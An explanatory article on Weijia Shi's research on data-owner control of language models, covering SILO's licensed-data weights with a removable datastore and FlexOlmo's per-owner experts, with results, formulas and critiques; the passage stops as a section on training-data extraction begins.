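# Weijia Shi on data owners' control of language models: SILO and FlexOlmo

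## What problem do SILO and FlexOlmo address, and what was Weijia Shi's part in them?

SILO (2023) and FlexOlmo (2025) are designs that keep some of a large language model's text separable from the rest, so that an owner can withdraw it after training. SILO trains its weights only on public-domain and permissively licensed text and looks up legally riskier text in a removable store. FlexOlmo has a separately trained module for each data owner, and whoever runs the model can include or leave out each module. Both designs came largely from researchers at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a nonprofit laboratory in Seattle. One of them, Weijia Shi, co-authored SILO and is first author of FlexOlmo. Shi received a PhD from the University of Washington in 2026 with a dissertation on the same theme.

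### One model, one decision

A language model predicts text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. *Rethinking Data Use in Large Language Models* (Min, Hajishirzi and Zettlemoyer, 2025) defines the model's output as P(xₙ₊₁ | x₁, …, xₙ), the probability of each possible next token given the tokens x₁ to xₙ. These probabilities depend on the model's parameters, or weights, which are often billions of numbers set during training.

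Training adjusts a model's weights in many small steps. At each step, a program feeds the model a batch of text and checks how much probability the model gave to each token that actually came next. It then calculates whether raising or lowering each weight would increase that probability, and changes all the weights slightly in those directions. The update is θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − η∇L(θₜ), where θ is the set of weights, L is the prediction error on the current batch, and η controls the step size. Large models are trained on trillions of tokens this way.

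The usual measure of the result is perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts a text better. For N tokens, it equals exp(−(1/N) Σ log P(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)). A model that gave every correct token a probability of 1/20 would have a perplexity of 20, as if it were guessing among twenty equally likely tokens.

The training formula also explains why a text is hard to remove from a trained model. The correction for one novel depends on θₜ, the weights when the novel came up, which in turn depend on every earlier batch. Every later correction starts from weights that the novel has already shifted. The novel's influence is a small change spread across all the weights, mixed with the influence of everything else. Deleting the file from the training collection afterwards does not change the model. Ai2 (2025) quotes the WIRED journalist Will Knight, who likened removing data from a model to recovering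 the eggs from a finished cake.

When developers pool web pages, books, code and forum posts in one training run, they decide whether to include each text once, before training, and for every later use. A publisher cannot allow its archive to be used for one group of users and refuse it to another. If a licence runs out, the model's weights stay as they are. If an owner refuses permission after training, the developer can be certain of honouring the refusal only by training again without the text, which costs roughly as much as the first run. In *SILO Language Models*, Min, Gururangan and colleagues (2023) raise this cost in connection with the European Union's data protection law, the GDPR, which gives people a right to the erasure of their personal data. Developers could leave out all doubtful text from the start, but the same researchers found that a model trained only on low-risk text,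 such as government documents and books out of copyright, did much worse on kinds of text that its training data did not cover.

The starting point for FlexOlmo was text that never reaches the pool. In *Breaking the Language Model Monolith*, Shi (2026) gives the examples of medical records, legal documents and proprietary scientific data, which their holders cannot give to a model developer. The established solution is federated learning, in which participants keep their data and share only updates to the weights. But they have to synchronise those updates throughout training, and Shi argues that the expense and the loss of performance have kept adoption low. Federated learning also normally produces one shared set of weights, so a participant who wants to leave later faces the same obstacle as the novelist.

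### Shi's diagnosis

In the research statement on her website, Shi calls current model development "monolithic", meaning that developers centralise all data and encode it in a single model. She writes that this makes targeted changes to add knowledge, improve behaviour or remove data "nearly impossible without (very expensive) retraining".

A developer can give a finished model new knowledge by placing text in its input, as Shi's earlier work did with GPT-3. There is no comparably easy way to remove knowledge, and the case for SILO and FlexOlmo rests mostly on removal.

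In *Beyond Monolithic Language Models*, a guest lecture given before FlexOlmo, Shi objected to treating all pretraining data alike. The slides divided it into public, copyrighted and private text, plus benchmark questions that had leaked into the training set. As an example of private text, Shi showed a model supplying the digits after a prompt that began "My SSN is" (a US social security number). Shi ended by proposing "Models with Data Provenance", in which different components learn from data of different origins and an operator can switch components off to suit the query. The uses Shi listed included copyright takedowns, removing private data and deployment in schools. FlexOlmo comes close to a full version of this proposal.

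### Why removal after training is hard

Owners have to know that a developer used their text before they can ask for its removal, but developers rarely publish their training data. Shi, Anirudh Ajith and colleagues devised a test, Min-K% Prob, to detect whether a passage was used in training. It averages the log-probabilities of the k per cent of the passage's tokens to which the model assigns the lowest probability. A passage from the training data tends to contain fewer very improbable tokens. They tried the test on Wikipedia articles about events before and after the models' training cutoffs. Shi's dissertation reports an average AUC of 0.72, against 0.67 for the best rival method. AUC is the chance that a test ranks a random seen passage above a random unseen one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. A score of 0.72 is clearly better than that, but an author would have trouble using the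 test to prove a claim about one short text.

Machine unlearning means trying to remove the influence of chosen data from a model already trained on it. Shi, Jaechan Lee, Yangsibo Huang and colleagues built a benchmark for it, MUSE, and tested eight unlearning algorithms on the Harry Potter books and BBC news articles. Most of the algorithms stopped the model from reciting the text or answering questions about it, but almost all left statistical traces showing that the model had been trained on it. The most thorough algorithms also damaged the model's general ability the most. All of them worked less well as the amount of text to remove grew or as removal requests accumulated.

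The traces can come from an aggressive algorithm that makes the unwanted text less probable than it would be to a model that had never seen it, which an observer can detect. Shi acknowledges that MUSE is limited by testing only two collections and using a single probe, Min-K% Prob, to look for traces. A better probe would hardly improve the algorithms' results, because it could only find more leaks. In the 2026 dissertation, Shi still describes practical unlearning as an open problem.

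In 2024, Shi also worked with Boyi Wei, Yangsibo Huang and others to test whether language models could support anything like the takedown requests that copyright holders send to search engines. One method they tested was an instruction in the prompt. Databricks, for instance, told its model DBRX that it had not been trained on copyrighted books and should not recite them. Another method compared the output with protected text and made the model try again if the two were too similar. These two methods restrain only the output and leave the model's weights unchanged. A third was unlearning. Shi reported in the lecture that no method both limited the copyright risk and kept the model useful.

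If text is hard to remove from a model's weights, the alternative is to decide before training where it goes. Shi distinguished two kinds of modularity in the abstract of *Breaking the Language Model Monolith*, a talk at the University of Chicago in February 2026. External modularity attaches tools such as retrievers to a model, while internal modularity builds the model itself from separately trained parts. SILO relies on retrieval and FlexOlmo on separately trained parts, and Shi had worked on both approaches before these projects.

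### Retrieval: text beside the weights

Retrieval means finding the passages in a large collection that are relevant to the input. Min and colleagues call language models nonparametric when they combine learned weights with a datastore, a collection of raw text that the model searches when it runs. Predictions from the weights alone are parametric. A datastore is easy to edit because deleting a document removes it from every later search.

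One way for a model to draw on a datastore is the kNN-LM, which Urvashi Khandelwal and colleagues introduced in 2020. A kNN-LM finds the stored contexts most similar to the current one and uses the tokens that followed them to adjust its next-token probabilities. Shi's first work in this area, kNN-Prompt, extended this method to tasks for which the model receives no worked examples. Shi wrote it with Julian Michael, Suchin Gururangan and Luke Zettlemoyer. Gururangan and Zettlemoyer later worked on SILO.

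Retrieval in context is simpler to picture: a search component finds a relevant passage and puts it in the model's input ahead of the question. Shi's contribution here is REPLUG, which treats the language model as a sealed box. The retriever picks the k documents most similar to the input c. The system places each document d in front of c separately, runs the model once for each, and averages the resulting predictions:

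p(y | c) = Σ λ(d, c) · p(y | d, c)

The weight λ(d, c) is larger for documents more similar to the input. A variant also trains the retriever to favor documents that make the correct continuation more probable. Neither version changes the language model. On the Pile, a large public collection of text, REPLUG cut the prediction error of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 from 0.80 to 0.77 bits per byte (a measure related to perplexity, where lower is better), and to 0.75 with the trained retriever. These gains are modest, and retrieving ten documents made a smaller GPT-3 model take 1.7 times as long to produce each answer.

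REPLUG does not give data owners control, because GPT-3 had already been trained on a great deal of web text. Deleting a document from the datastore does not remove what the weights retain from it. The weights can also override the datastore. Shi gives the example of Meta's LLaMA, which may be given a passage saying that Argentina won the World Cup in 1978, 1986 and 2022 and still answer that Argentina has won twice. On a test whose passages contradict what models learned in training, a 30-billion-parameter LLaMA scored 9.6. A decoding method by Shi, Xiaochuang Han and colleagues, which amplifies the passage's effect on the prediction, raised the score to 37.7. So opting out by deletion requires both an editable datastore and weights that were never trained on the text. SILO combines the two, and Min and colleagues cite Shi's 2023 work as one of two sources for retrieval in context.

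### Experts: text in its own weights

A mixture of experts is a model whose layers contain several parallel sub-networks, called experts. A small set of weights, called the router, picks the few experts that process each token. Developers usually choose this design to save computation, since the model can have many weights but use only a fraction of them for each token.

In a mixture-of-experts model, all the experts and the router normally train together on pooled text, and any expert may receive tokens from any source. Switching off one expert would therefore damage the model without removing any particular owner's contribution.

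This requires training each expert separately. In *Branch-Train-Merge* (2022), Margaret Li, Gururangan and colleagues showed that experts trained separately on different domains can match or beat a jointly trained model once merged. Shi co-authored a successor, *Scaling Expert Language Models with Unsupervised Domain Discovery* (2023), which sorts a collection into clusters of related documents and trains one expert on each. Neither project dealt with owners who refuse to show one another their data. Shi presents FlexOlmo as the extension of Branch-Train-Merge to that case, and credits the broader vision to Colin Raffel, a member of the dissertation committee. Raffel had proposed in 2023 that people build machine-learning models the way they build open-source software, from parts that different groups develop independently.

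### Who did what

Sewon Min and Suchin Gururangan led SILO and are credited as equal contributors. Shi is fourth of seven authors in the version published at ICLR, a machine-learning conference (Min, Gururangan and colleagues, 2024). Shi's dissertation has a section on FlexOlmo but does not discuss SILO. Min returned to SILO in the 2025 survey with Hannaneh Hajishirzi and Zettlemoyer, which presents it as an answer to problems of copyright, attribution and the right to be forgotten. Shi's influence on SILO is easiest to trace through the retrieval methods.

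Credit for FlexOlmo is more evenly shared. Shi is the first of its 23 authors and Min is the last. Ai2 calls Min the research lead and says that Min created FlexOlmo with Shi, Akshita Bhagia and Kevin Farhat. Five people co-wrote both papers: Min, Shi, Hajishirzi, and Shi's doctoral advisers, Zettlemoyer and Noah A. Smith.

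## How does SILO keep legally risky text out of the weights, and how well does it work?

SILO's performance depends on how much its weights can learn from low-risk text alone and how much of the shortfall a datastore of riskier text can make up.

### The Open License Corpus

Min and colleagues assembled the training text from 17 sources and called it the Open License Corpus. It contains 228 billion tokens, mostly in English, under three classes of licence:

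- **Public domain** text carries no restrictions, because the copyright has expired, the creator has waived it or the law never granted one. This class supplies 31 billion tokens, 86% of them legal texts such as court decisions.
- **Permissive software licences** (MIT, Apache and BSD) allow free reuse on light conditions, such as including a copy of the licence. They add 68 billion tokens, mostly code from GitHub.
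- **Attribution licences**, such as Creative Commons BY, allow reuse by anyone who credits the creator. They add 129 billion tokens, mainly scientific papers and Wikipedia.

Everything else counted as risky, including text licensed only for non-commercial use and web pages with no clear licence. The team trained three 1.3-billion-parameter models: one on public domain text, one on that text plus the software class, and one on the whole corpus. They used the second model for their main experiments because nobody has settled what crediting a creator would mean for a language model. On one reading, every output would need a list of the sources that contributed most to it.

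Min and colleagues warn that the sorting is imperfect. Some Project Gutenberg books are out of copyright in the United States but not elsewhere, and the team did not filter out personal information. They also counted comments from the forum Hacker News as MIT-licensed. Kandpal, Lester and colleagues object in *The Common Pile v0.1* (2025) that these comments have no open licence. If they are right, even the middle model was trained on some text that SILO's rule should have excluded.

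A larger problem is that the corpus has little or no text of some common kinds. Books are 1.3% of it, against 14% of the Pile, and news is 0.1%. It has no general web pages, which are a quarter of the Pile. Code, science and law make up 69% of the corpus, and code and law alone make up 86% of the part used to train the middle model.

Without a datastore, SILO's middle model roughly matched Pythia-1.4B, an open model trained on the Pile with a similar amount of computation, on some kinds of text but fell far behind on others. Its perplexity (lower is better) was 5.7 on court opinions, against Pythia's 5.6, and 12.5 on old books, against 13.1. But it was 23.3 on news, against 12.0, and 13.2 on emails from the energy company Enron, against 6.9. SILO tended to fall further behind on test domains that shared less vocabulary with its training text (a correlation of −0.72).

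Adding more training text helped little on domains it didn't resemble. The attribution class more than doubled the corpus and brought in Wikipedia. Perplexity fell from 20.3 to 11.3 on Wikipedia, but only from 23.3 to 21.2 on news.

### How kNN-LM looks up the next token

The more successful of SILO's two lookup methods is the kNN-LM, which Khandelwal, Levy and colleagues described in *Generalization through Memorization* (2019). Building its datastore takes one pass through the text and does not change the model's weights. For each token, the model turns the preceding context into a vector, a list of numbers (2,048 in SILO). The datastore records this vector as a key and the token as its value.

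To make a prediction, the model turns the current context x into a vector f(x) in the same way. A search program then finds the k stored keys closest to it. A good model gives similar vectors to contexts that are likely to be followed by nearly the same words, even if the contexts are worded differently, such as "Dickens is the author of" and "Dickens wrote".

The program next converts distances into probabilities. For a possible next token y, it adds up the neighbours that have y as their value, and gives closer neighbours more weight:

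p_kNN(y | x) ∝ Σ 1[vᵢ = y] · exp(−d(kᵢ, f(x)))

The sum runs over the retrieved neighbours. kᵢ is a neighbour's key, vᵢ is its value (a token), and d is the distance between two vectors. The term 1[vᵢ = y] equals 1 if the neighbour's token is y and 0 otherwise. The sign ∝ means the program divides by the total so that the probabilities add up to 1.

The 2023 version of the SILO paper by Min and colleagues omits the exponential, which must be a slip. Without it, dividing by the total would give the most distant neighbours the most weight. The 2024 conference version includes the exponential.

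Finally, the kNN-LM mixes these probabilities with those from the weights:

p(y | x) = λ · p_kNN(y | x) + (1 − λ) · p_LM(y | x)

The developer chooses λ, between 0 and 1, by trying values on sample text. Khandelwal and colleagues found that 0.25 worked best on the kind of text their model had trained on, and that 0.65, which gives the datastore more weight, worked best on an unfamiliar kind.

Suppose the current text ends with "a jet of", and the three nearest stored contexts are at distances 1, 2 and 3. "Green" followed the first and third, and "water" followed the second. The contexts' weights are exp(−1) = 0.368, exp(−2) = 0.135 and exp(−3) = 0.050, which total 0.553. The datastore gives "green" a probability of (0.368 + 0.050) / 0.553 = 0.76 and "water" 0.24. If the model alone gives "green" 0.10 and "water" 0.30, then with λ = 0.5 the final probabilities are 0.43 for "green" and 0.27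 for "water".

Suppose both "green" entries came from one novel, and its owner withdraws it. The operator deletes the entries, and the search then returns the next nearest contexts from other texts. The 0.10 from the weights stays, but the model did not learn it from the novel.

Earlier evidence suggested that lookup could replace some training. Khandelwal and colleagues trained one model on 100 million tokens of Wikipedia, which reached a perplexity of 19.6, and another on all 3 billion, which reached 15.2. When the first model could look up the 3 billion tokens without training on them, its perplexity fell to 13.7, better than the model trained on all of them.

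Another of their experiments is closer to SILO's situation because it tested a model on an unfamiliar kind of text. A model trained on Wikipedia had a perplexity of 34.8 on books, and adding a datastore of books cut this to 20.5. A model trained on books scored 11.9, so the datastore closed more than half of the gap, but the remaining gap was still wide.

### Retrieval in context

SILO's other method, retrieval in context, stores ordinary passages of 1,024 tokens. BM25, a keyword-based search program, selects one to put in front of the current text.

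This is faster than kNN-LM, but the passage can influence the output only through the weights, so its effect depends on how well the model handles an unfamiliar kind of text. kNN-LM uses the stored tokens to adjust the output probabilities directly. Min and colleagues also tried averaging predictions over ten passages, as in Shi's REPLUG. This lowered perplexity on news from 14.8 to 13.5 but took ten times as long, so they used one passage.

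### Results against Pythia

The main test ran the middle model on eight kinds of text that its training data covered poorly or not at all. This table gives the perplexities Min and colleagues measured, with the share of the gap to Pythia that kNN-LM closed.

| Test text | SILO, no datastore | SILO, retrieval in context | SILO, kNN-LM | Pythia | Gap closed by kNN-LM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub code | 2.7 | 2.4 | 2.4 | 2.4 | 100% |
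| Medical grant abstracts | 19.2 | 18.5 | 15.0 | 11.1 | 52% |
| Wikipedia | 20.3 | 19.4 | 14.5 | 9.1 | 52% |
| News | 23.3 | 16.8 | 8.0 | 12.0 | 135% |
| Books3 (mostly copyrighted books) | 19.3 | 18.6 | 17.4 | 12.6 | 28% |
| Enron emails | 13.2 | 9.9 | 5.9 | 6.9 | 116% |
| Amazon reviews | 34.9 | 33.7 | 26.0 | 23.0 | 75% |
| Clinical notes | 19.0 | 15.6 | 6.6 | 13.1 | 210% |
| **Average** | **19.0** | **16.9** | **12.0** | **11.3** | **91%** |

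The claim that SILO closes 90% of the gap with Pythia comes from the bottom row. Without a datastore, SILO trailed Pythia by 7.7 points (19.0 − 11.3). Adding a datastore with kNN-LM reduced that gap by 7.0 points (19.0 − 12.0).

In this average, large wins in some domains offset losses in others. SILO beat Pythia by 4.0 points on news, 1.0 on emails and 6.5 on clinical notes, but remained 3.0 to 5.4 points behind on reviews, grant abstracts, books and Wikipedia. If the gap closed is capped at 100% in each domain where SILO overtook Pythia, the average across the eight domains is about 76%.

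The wins are probably due in large part to repetition. In one example from Min and colleagues, an Enron email announces when a television interview will be available, and the text retrieved from the datastore is an almost identical announcement of another interview. In a news example, the test article and the retrieved article quote the same remark by a wrestler. Khandelwal and colleagues had likewise found that lookup helps most with names, facts and near-duplicate sentences. Novels repeat one another much less, which fits the poor result on Books3, the most relevant result for fiction publishers.

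A larger datastore helped in every domain, and Min and colleagues suggest that further growth might let SILO match Pythia. On Wikipedia, growing the datastore from 51 million to 1,024 million tokens cut perplexity from 16.8 to 14.2, or about 0.6 points per doubling. Reaching Pythia's 9.0 at that rate would take a datastore a few hundred times larger still. English Wikipedia has only about 3 billion tokens, so most of the extra text would have to come from elsewhere and might help less.

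To find the source of the remaining gap, the team replaced parts of SILO with parts of Pythia. Using Pythia's context vectors made little difference, but using its next-token predictions helped a lot. A model trained on narrow text can therefore recognise similar contexts in unfamiliar text, even though it predicts that text badly. This also explains why kNN-LM beat retrieval in context, which relies on the weights for every prediction.

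The team also tested SILO on ten classification tasks, using Shi's kNN-Prompt to apply the datastore. With the datastore, average accuracy rose from 57.0% to 71.1%, compared with 70.8% for Pythia. Six of the ten tasks involved classifying reviews as positive or negative, and for five of those the datastore held film reviews. The gains therefore extend beyond perplexity, but these results don't show that SILO can write or reason as well as Pythia.

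### The Harry Potter test

To see what withdrawal does, Min and colleagues measured perplexity on each of the seven Harry Potter novels in turn. They compared a datastore that contained the other six novels with one that contained no Harry Potter at all. Both held about a billion tokens from Books3. The averages over the seven novels were:

| Model | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| SILO, no datastore | 17.4 |
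| SILO, datastore without Harry Potter | 16.5 |
| SILO, datastore with the other six novels | 12.9 |
| Pythia | 10.1 |

Removing the six novels wiped out most of the datastore's benefit. The 0.9 points that remained came from other books.

The datastore never included the novel being tested, so the experiment measures how much the other books in a series help a model predict that one, through shared names, places and stock phrases. In one example from the sixth novel, the model correctly predicted "Azkaban", the wizards' prison, because the search had found a sentence in the fourth novel about someone being sent there. The search also allows attribution, because the operator can see which passage supported a prediction.

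The experiment did not test whether SILO would copy text verbatim from a book in its datastore. Min and colleagues acknowledge that the design does not by itself prevent this.

SILO's design guarantees that deleted datastore entries have no further effect, but other copies of the same text in the datastore would still have one, as would quotations from it in the training text. Kandpal and colleagues note that even public domain government publications can quote books still in copyright.

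### Limits of the comparison

For each test domain, the team gave SILO a datastore of the same kind of text as the test, and tuned λ and the number of neighbours on samples from that domain. An ordinary user could not count on having the right datastore and settings already chosen. Min and colleagues leave a single datastore covering all domains to future work.

The 0.7-point gap in the averages compares SILO with a datastore to Pythia without one, so it understates how much performance a developer loses by keeping risky text out of the weights. Pythia also improves with a datastore. Retrieval in context lowered its perplexity from 10.9 to 8.2 on a sample of news and from 7.6 to 6.3 on emails. The team reports that Pythia with kNN-LM outperforms SILO with kNN-LM.

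Lookup is also slow. On one graphics processor, SILO handled 1,829 tokens a second without a datastore, 420 with retrieval in context and 14 with the full kNN-LM datastore. The machine had unusually slow storage, which exaggerates the difference. A less thorough search increased the kNN-LM speed to 71 tokens a second and raised perplexity by only 0.4 points. The team had already compressed each stored vector to 64 bytes, which reduced disk space by 98% with a similar loss of accuracy.

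Both models date from 2023 and are tiny by 2026 standards. The experiments do not show whether the gap would grow or shrink in a model a hundred times larger.

### Is openly licensed text still too narrow?

Larger collections of openly licensed text have since weakened SILO's premise that such text is too narrow on its own. The main one is the Common Pile, which Nikhil Kandpal and Brian Lester led with Colin Raffel. It has 7.6 terabytes of text from 30 sources, compared with 0.85 terabytes in the Open License Corpus.

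Kandpal and colleagues trained identical 1.7-billion-parameter models, each on 28 billion tokens from a different collection, and averaged their scores on seven benchmarks of knowledge and common sense. The model trained on the Open License Corpus scored 37.3, the one trained on the Pile 39.6, and the one trained on a filtered version of the Common Pile 40.8. By this measure, openly licensed text had overtaken the Pile, which gave Pythia its advantage over SILO. But unlicensed collections had improved too, and the model trained on FineWeb, a carefully filtered web collection, scored 43.7.

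The team then trained Comma, a model with 7 billion parameters. After 1 trillion tokens it averaged 54.7 on eleven benchmarks, against 53.4 for Meta's original LLaMA of the same size and training length. A version trained on 2 trillion tokens scored 57.4, against 55.8 for Llama 2. Comma was strong on code and academic knowledge but weak on everyday situations. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most likely continuation of an ordinary scene, the first version scored 62.6 and LLaMA 76.2. Kandpal and colleagues link this weakness to a shortage of personal blogs and text about hobbies and sports in their data. SILO had the same kind of gap, but a much larger one.

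The amount of openly licensed text is also limited. To reach 1 trillion tokens, the Comma team repeated many sources six times, and for 2 trillion they repeated some sources up to 16 times. The Chinese company Alibaba trained Qwen3 8B, a model of similar size, on 36 trillion tokens, and it averaged 71.3. *Common Corpus* (2025) describes another open collection, with about 2 trillion tokens in many languages, as large enough only for small models. *The German Commons* (2025) adds 154 billion tokens of openly licensed German text.

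Models can stretch the supply by writing more text. In *MixtureVitae*, Nguyen, May and colleagues (2025) combined permissively licensed text, including news and law from the Open License Corpus, with government web pages and a large amount of machine-written exercises. They report that a 1.7-billion-parameter model trained on this mixture performed nearly as well as models trained on the best unlicensed web text.

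In *open-sci-ref-0.02*, a project with several of the same authors, Nezhurina, Raj and colleagues (2025) found that most of this success came from two benchmarks that favor models trained on exercises. On the other nine, the mixture averaged 0.59, while FineWeb-Edu, a web collection filtered for educational value, averaged 0.64. The Common Pile's training data also trailed the best web collections in their tests. They conclude that licensing alone does not predict performance, and that filtering and the mix of sources also matter.

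Machine-written text also reopens the legal question. Nguyen and colleagues accept it if a permissively licensed model generated it from permissively licensed material. Kandpal and colleagues exclude it, because a model with an open licence may have been trained on unlicensed text, and nobody has established whether the output of such a model is free to use.

Researchers have also used openly licensed models to restrain copying by other models. *Anchored Decoding* (2026) introduces TinyComma, a model of 1.8 billion parameters trained only on the Common Pile, and runs it beside a "risky" model. At each token, the system keeps the risky model's probabilities if they are close enough to TinyComma's, and otherwise moves them towards TinyComma's until the difference is within a set limit. This method needs no datastore, but owners cannot withdraw text that the risky model has already learned.

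The premise now holds less for general ability than it did in 2023, at least in models of Comma's size, but it still holds for particular texts. The benchmarks that Comma did well on do not measure how well a model predicts a recent novel, a newspaper archive or a hospital's clinical notes. A corpus limited to open licences will contain few recent novels or newspaper archives and almost no clinical notes.

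## How does FlexOlmo let a data owner join or leave a finished model?

SILO keeps high-risk text out of the model's weights. In the SILO paper, Min and colleagues suggested, as future work, that a developer might also reduce legal risk by training some experts on low-risk data and others on high-risk data, so that the high-risk text would have its own weights. FlexOlmo develops this idea, with one expert for each data owner.

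Shi, Bhagia and colleagues (2025) designed FlexOlmo to meet two conditions. Training must not require anyone to have access to all the owners' data, and deleting an owner's expert must remove everything the model learned from that owner's data.

### How an owner trains an expert

A developer first trains a public model on public text and gives a copy to every data owner. The model is a transformer, the usual architecture for language models, which processes text through a stack of layers. In each layer, an attention component brings in information from earlier tokens, and then a feedforward network processes each token separately. FlexOlmo's experts are alternative versions of these feedforward networks.

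A newspaper that wanted to contribute its archive would take these steps:

1. It copies the public model's feedforward network in every layer and puts the copy beside the original, which makes a mixture of two experts.
2. It trains the copy on its archive, while the original and the attention components stay frozen.
3. In the same training run, it learns a row of numbers that the router will use to decide when this expert should process a token.
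4. It sends the trained copy and the row to whoever assembles the final model. The archive stays with the newspaper.

Owners can do this at different times and without contacting one another, which federated learning does not allow.

In FlexOlmo, each data owner trains a copy alongside the same frozen original, which makes it compatible with copies that other owners have trained. Shi and colleagues found that experts trained on their own data without the frozen original diverged too much to work together in one model.

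### How the experts join

The router gives each expert a score for each token, r(x)ᵢ = rᵢ · x. Here x is the vector that represents the token at that layer, and rᵢ is the expert's row, a vector of the same length. The score is higher when the two vectors point in similar directions. The layer's output is

y = Σ softmax(r(x)ᵢ) · Mᵢ(x)

The sum runs over the k experts with the highest scores. Mᵢ(x) is the output of expert i, and the softmax function turns scores into positive weights that are larger for higher scores.

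FlexOlmo has each owner prepare one row alone instead of training all the rows together. The owner runs a sample of documents (1,000 in the experiments) through an existing program that turns documents into vectors, and averages the vectors to get the row's starting value. Training then adjusts the row along with the expert. The public model's row stays frozen, so every owner's scores have the same reference point. To merge the experts, the developer stacks the rows into one matrix and puts the feedforward networks side by side, with no further training.

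But each owner's row has competed only with the public model's row and never with another owner's. A newspaper's row might learn to score highly on anything unlike the public text, including legal opinions that another owner's expert would handle better. Shi and colleagues therefore add a negative number bᵢ, called a bias, to each owner's score. The newspaper's expert then beats the public one only if

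rᵢ · x + bᵢ > r_pub · x

To overcome this handicap, the row has to match the newspaper's text more closely, so the router selects the expert for a narrower range of tokens and the expert interferes less with the others.

The developer can also tune the router after merging. Each owner trains a small classifier to tell its own documents from public ones, and uses it to pick out the public documents most like its own. The developer then trains all the router's rows together on these documents and other public text, so the closed data stays with its owners.

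### What happens when an owner leaves

To withdraw an owner's data, the operator deletes the owner's expert and its row in the router. All other parameters stay the same. Suppose the router uses two experts per token, and for some token the public expert scores 2.0, the newspaper's 1.5 and a mathematics expert 0.5. A softmax over the top two scores gives the public expert a weight of 0.62 and the newspaper's 0.38. Once the newspaper leaves, the router uses the public and mathematics experts for that token, with weights of 0.82 and 0.18.

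Deleting the expert removes the archive's influence because the archive helped train only the expert's parameters. Ai2 tells owners that they "can decide when their data is active in the model", but the model's operator, not the data owner, deletes the expert.

Router tuning adjusts every row at once, so after an owner leaves, the remaining rows will still be slightly adapted to its expert and look-alike documents. An operator who wants a clean removal can go back to the untuned rows and tune them again without that owner. Owners can also withdraw only a whole expert. SILO's operator can delete one article from the datastore, but a newspaper that wanted to withdraw one article from FlexOlmo would have to retrain its expert.

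### The test model and its stand-in owners

Shi and colleagues trained a public model with 7 billion parameters on 1 trillion tokens of web text, which took 512 processors three days. Each expert then trained on 50 billion tokens. At the same processor time per token, that would take about 1,800 processor-hours, though the real figure would be somewhat higher because each token passes through two experts. A large publisher could afford this, but it is a real expense for a small one.

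The complete model has eight experts, including the public one, and 37 billion parameters. It uses four experts and 20 billion parameters for each token, so it needs nearly three times as much computation as the public model.

No real owner contributed closed data. The researchers assembled seven data sets to represent owners:

- **News** (158 billion tokens) and **creative writing** (202 billion), which a classifier picked out of the same web collection as the public text
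- **Educational text** (102 billion), from digitised PDFs
- **Code** (83 billion)
- **Academic papers** (59 billion), all open access
- **Mathematics** (20 billion)
- **Reddit** (10 billion), from posts collected before the site restricted access in 2023

The Reddit set is the least natural of these. The team chose forums by searching for posts relevant to questions from MMLU, a widely used test of academic knowledge, then had GPT-4o mini rewrite the posts as exam questions. This may have raised the model's MMLU scores.

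### Results

The first test used four experts: public, mathematics, code and educational text. The table shows average scores over eight groups of benchmarks, with mathematics and code also listed separately. The last column is the average of the other six groups, calculated from the published scores.

| Model | Average | Mathematics | Code | Other six groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public model | 36.9 | 8.1 | 1.0 | 47.7 |
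| Branch-Train-Merge | 43.4 | 21.2 | 22.3 | 50.6 |
| FlexOlmo without coordinated training | 38.8 | 19.3 | 10.3 | 46.7 |
| FlexOlmo without router tuning | 46.7 | 51.5 | 18.2 | 50.7 |
| FlexOlmo | 47.8 | 50.7 | 17.3 | 52.4 |
| Unrestricted training, equal compute | 46.3 | 49.4 | 22.2 | 49.8 |
| Unrestricted training, double compute | 51.5 | 53.4 | 27.0 | 55.3 |

Branch-Train-Merge was the best of the existing merging methods. It runs separately trained models side by side and averages their predictions, giving more weight to models that predict the input well. FlexOlmo did better overall but worse on code.

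The unrestricted models are mixtures of experts that the team trained on all the data together. Training one takes about twice as much compute as training FlexOlmo on the same amount of text. With equal compute, the unrestricted model was trained on only half the data and scored slightly lower than FlexOlmo. With all the data and double the compute, it scored 3.7 points higher. That gap is the best available estimate of how much performance is lost by training on the data separately, although part of it may come from the extra compute. The test used only 100 questions per task, so differences of about a point mean little.

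Coordinated training mattered most. Without it, the average fell to 38.8, and the merged model did worse than the public model on the six general groups. Removing the bias had a smaller effect, lowering the average from 46.7 to 45.8.

The second test used all eight experts, more tasks and up to 1,000 questions per task. The average rose from 42.4 for the public model to 52.4 for FlexOlmo, compared with 47.6 for Branch-Train-Merge. About half the gain came from mathematics and code, where the public model was very weak. The average over the other nine groups of tasks rose from 50.8 to 56.7. The team also trained an ordinary model on each of the seven closed data sets alone, and all seven models averaged less than the public model because they lost general abilities. The merged model kept those abilities and added the specialised ones. The team did not train an unrestricted model on all eight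 data sets, so it is unknown how much performance is lost at this size by training the experts separately.

Shi and colleagues report that FlexOlmo improves on the public model by an average of 41%. The averages above give smaller gains: 30% in the four-expert test (47.8 against 36.9) and 24% in the eight-expert test (52.4 against 42.4). Averaging the percentage gains of the separate groups gives a far larger figure, about 190% in the eight-expert test, because the code score started near zero. The version of *FLEXOLMO* presented at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, repeats the 41%, and neither version explains how Shi and colleagues calculated it. Their other headline figure, a 10.1% advantage over the best merging method, matches the four-expert averages.

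The recipe also worked on a stronger starting model. The team added experts for mathematics and code to a version of Ai2's OLMo 2 that had trained on 4 trillion tokens. The resulting FlexOlmo model averaged 52.8, against 49.8 for the released OLMo 2 7B, which had continued from the same checkpoint with the same training budget. But FlexOlmo needed 2.5 times as much computation to run. One developer held all the data in this test, so modular training may be useful even to developers who don't need to keep data owners apart.

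### Removing the news expert

To test withdrawal, the team deleted the news expert from the finished model. The model became worse at writing news articles, but its scores on unrelated tasks barely changed. An owner can therefore leave with little effect on the model's other abilities.

Removing the news expert was a mild test, however, because the public model already scored 76.0 on news writing, against 80.7 for the full FlexOlmo. Mathematics would have been more revealing, because the public model scored only 8.2 and FlexOlmo 48.5. The experiment also measured only performance, so the evidence that the archive's influence is gone still comes from the model's design.

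As with SILO, the guarantee does not cover copies of the text elsewhere. The news set and the public set came from the same web collection, so any news article the classifier missed would have stayed in the public model's training data.

### Can someone recover the training text?

An owner who contributes an expert keeps the data but shares weights trained on it. Language models can memorise passages from their training data, so Shi and colleagues tested whether someone could extract those passages.

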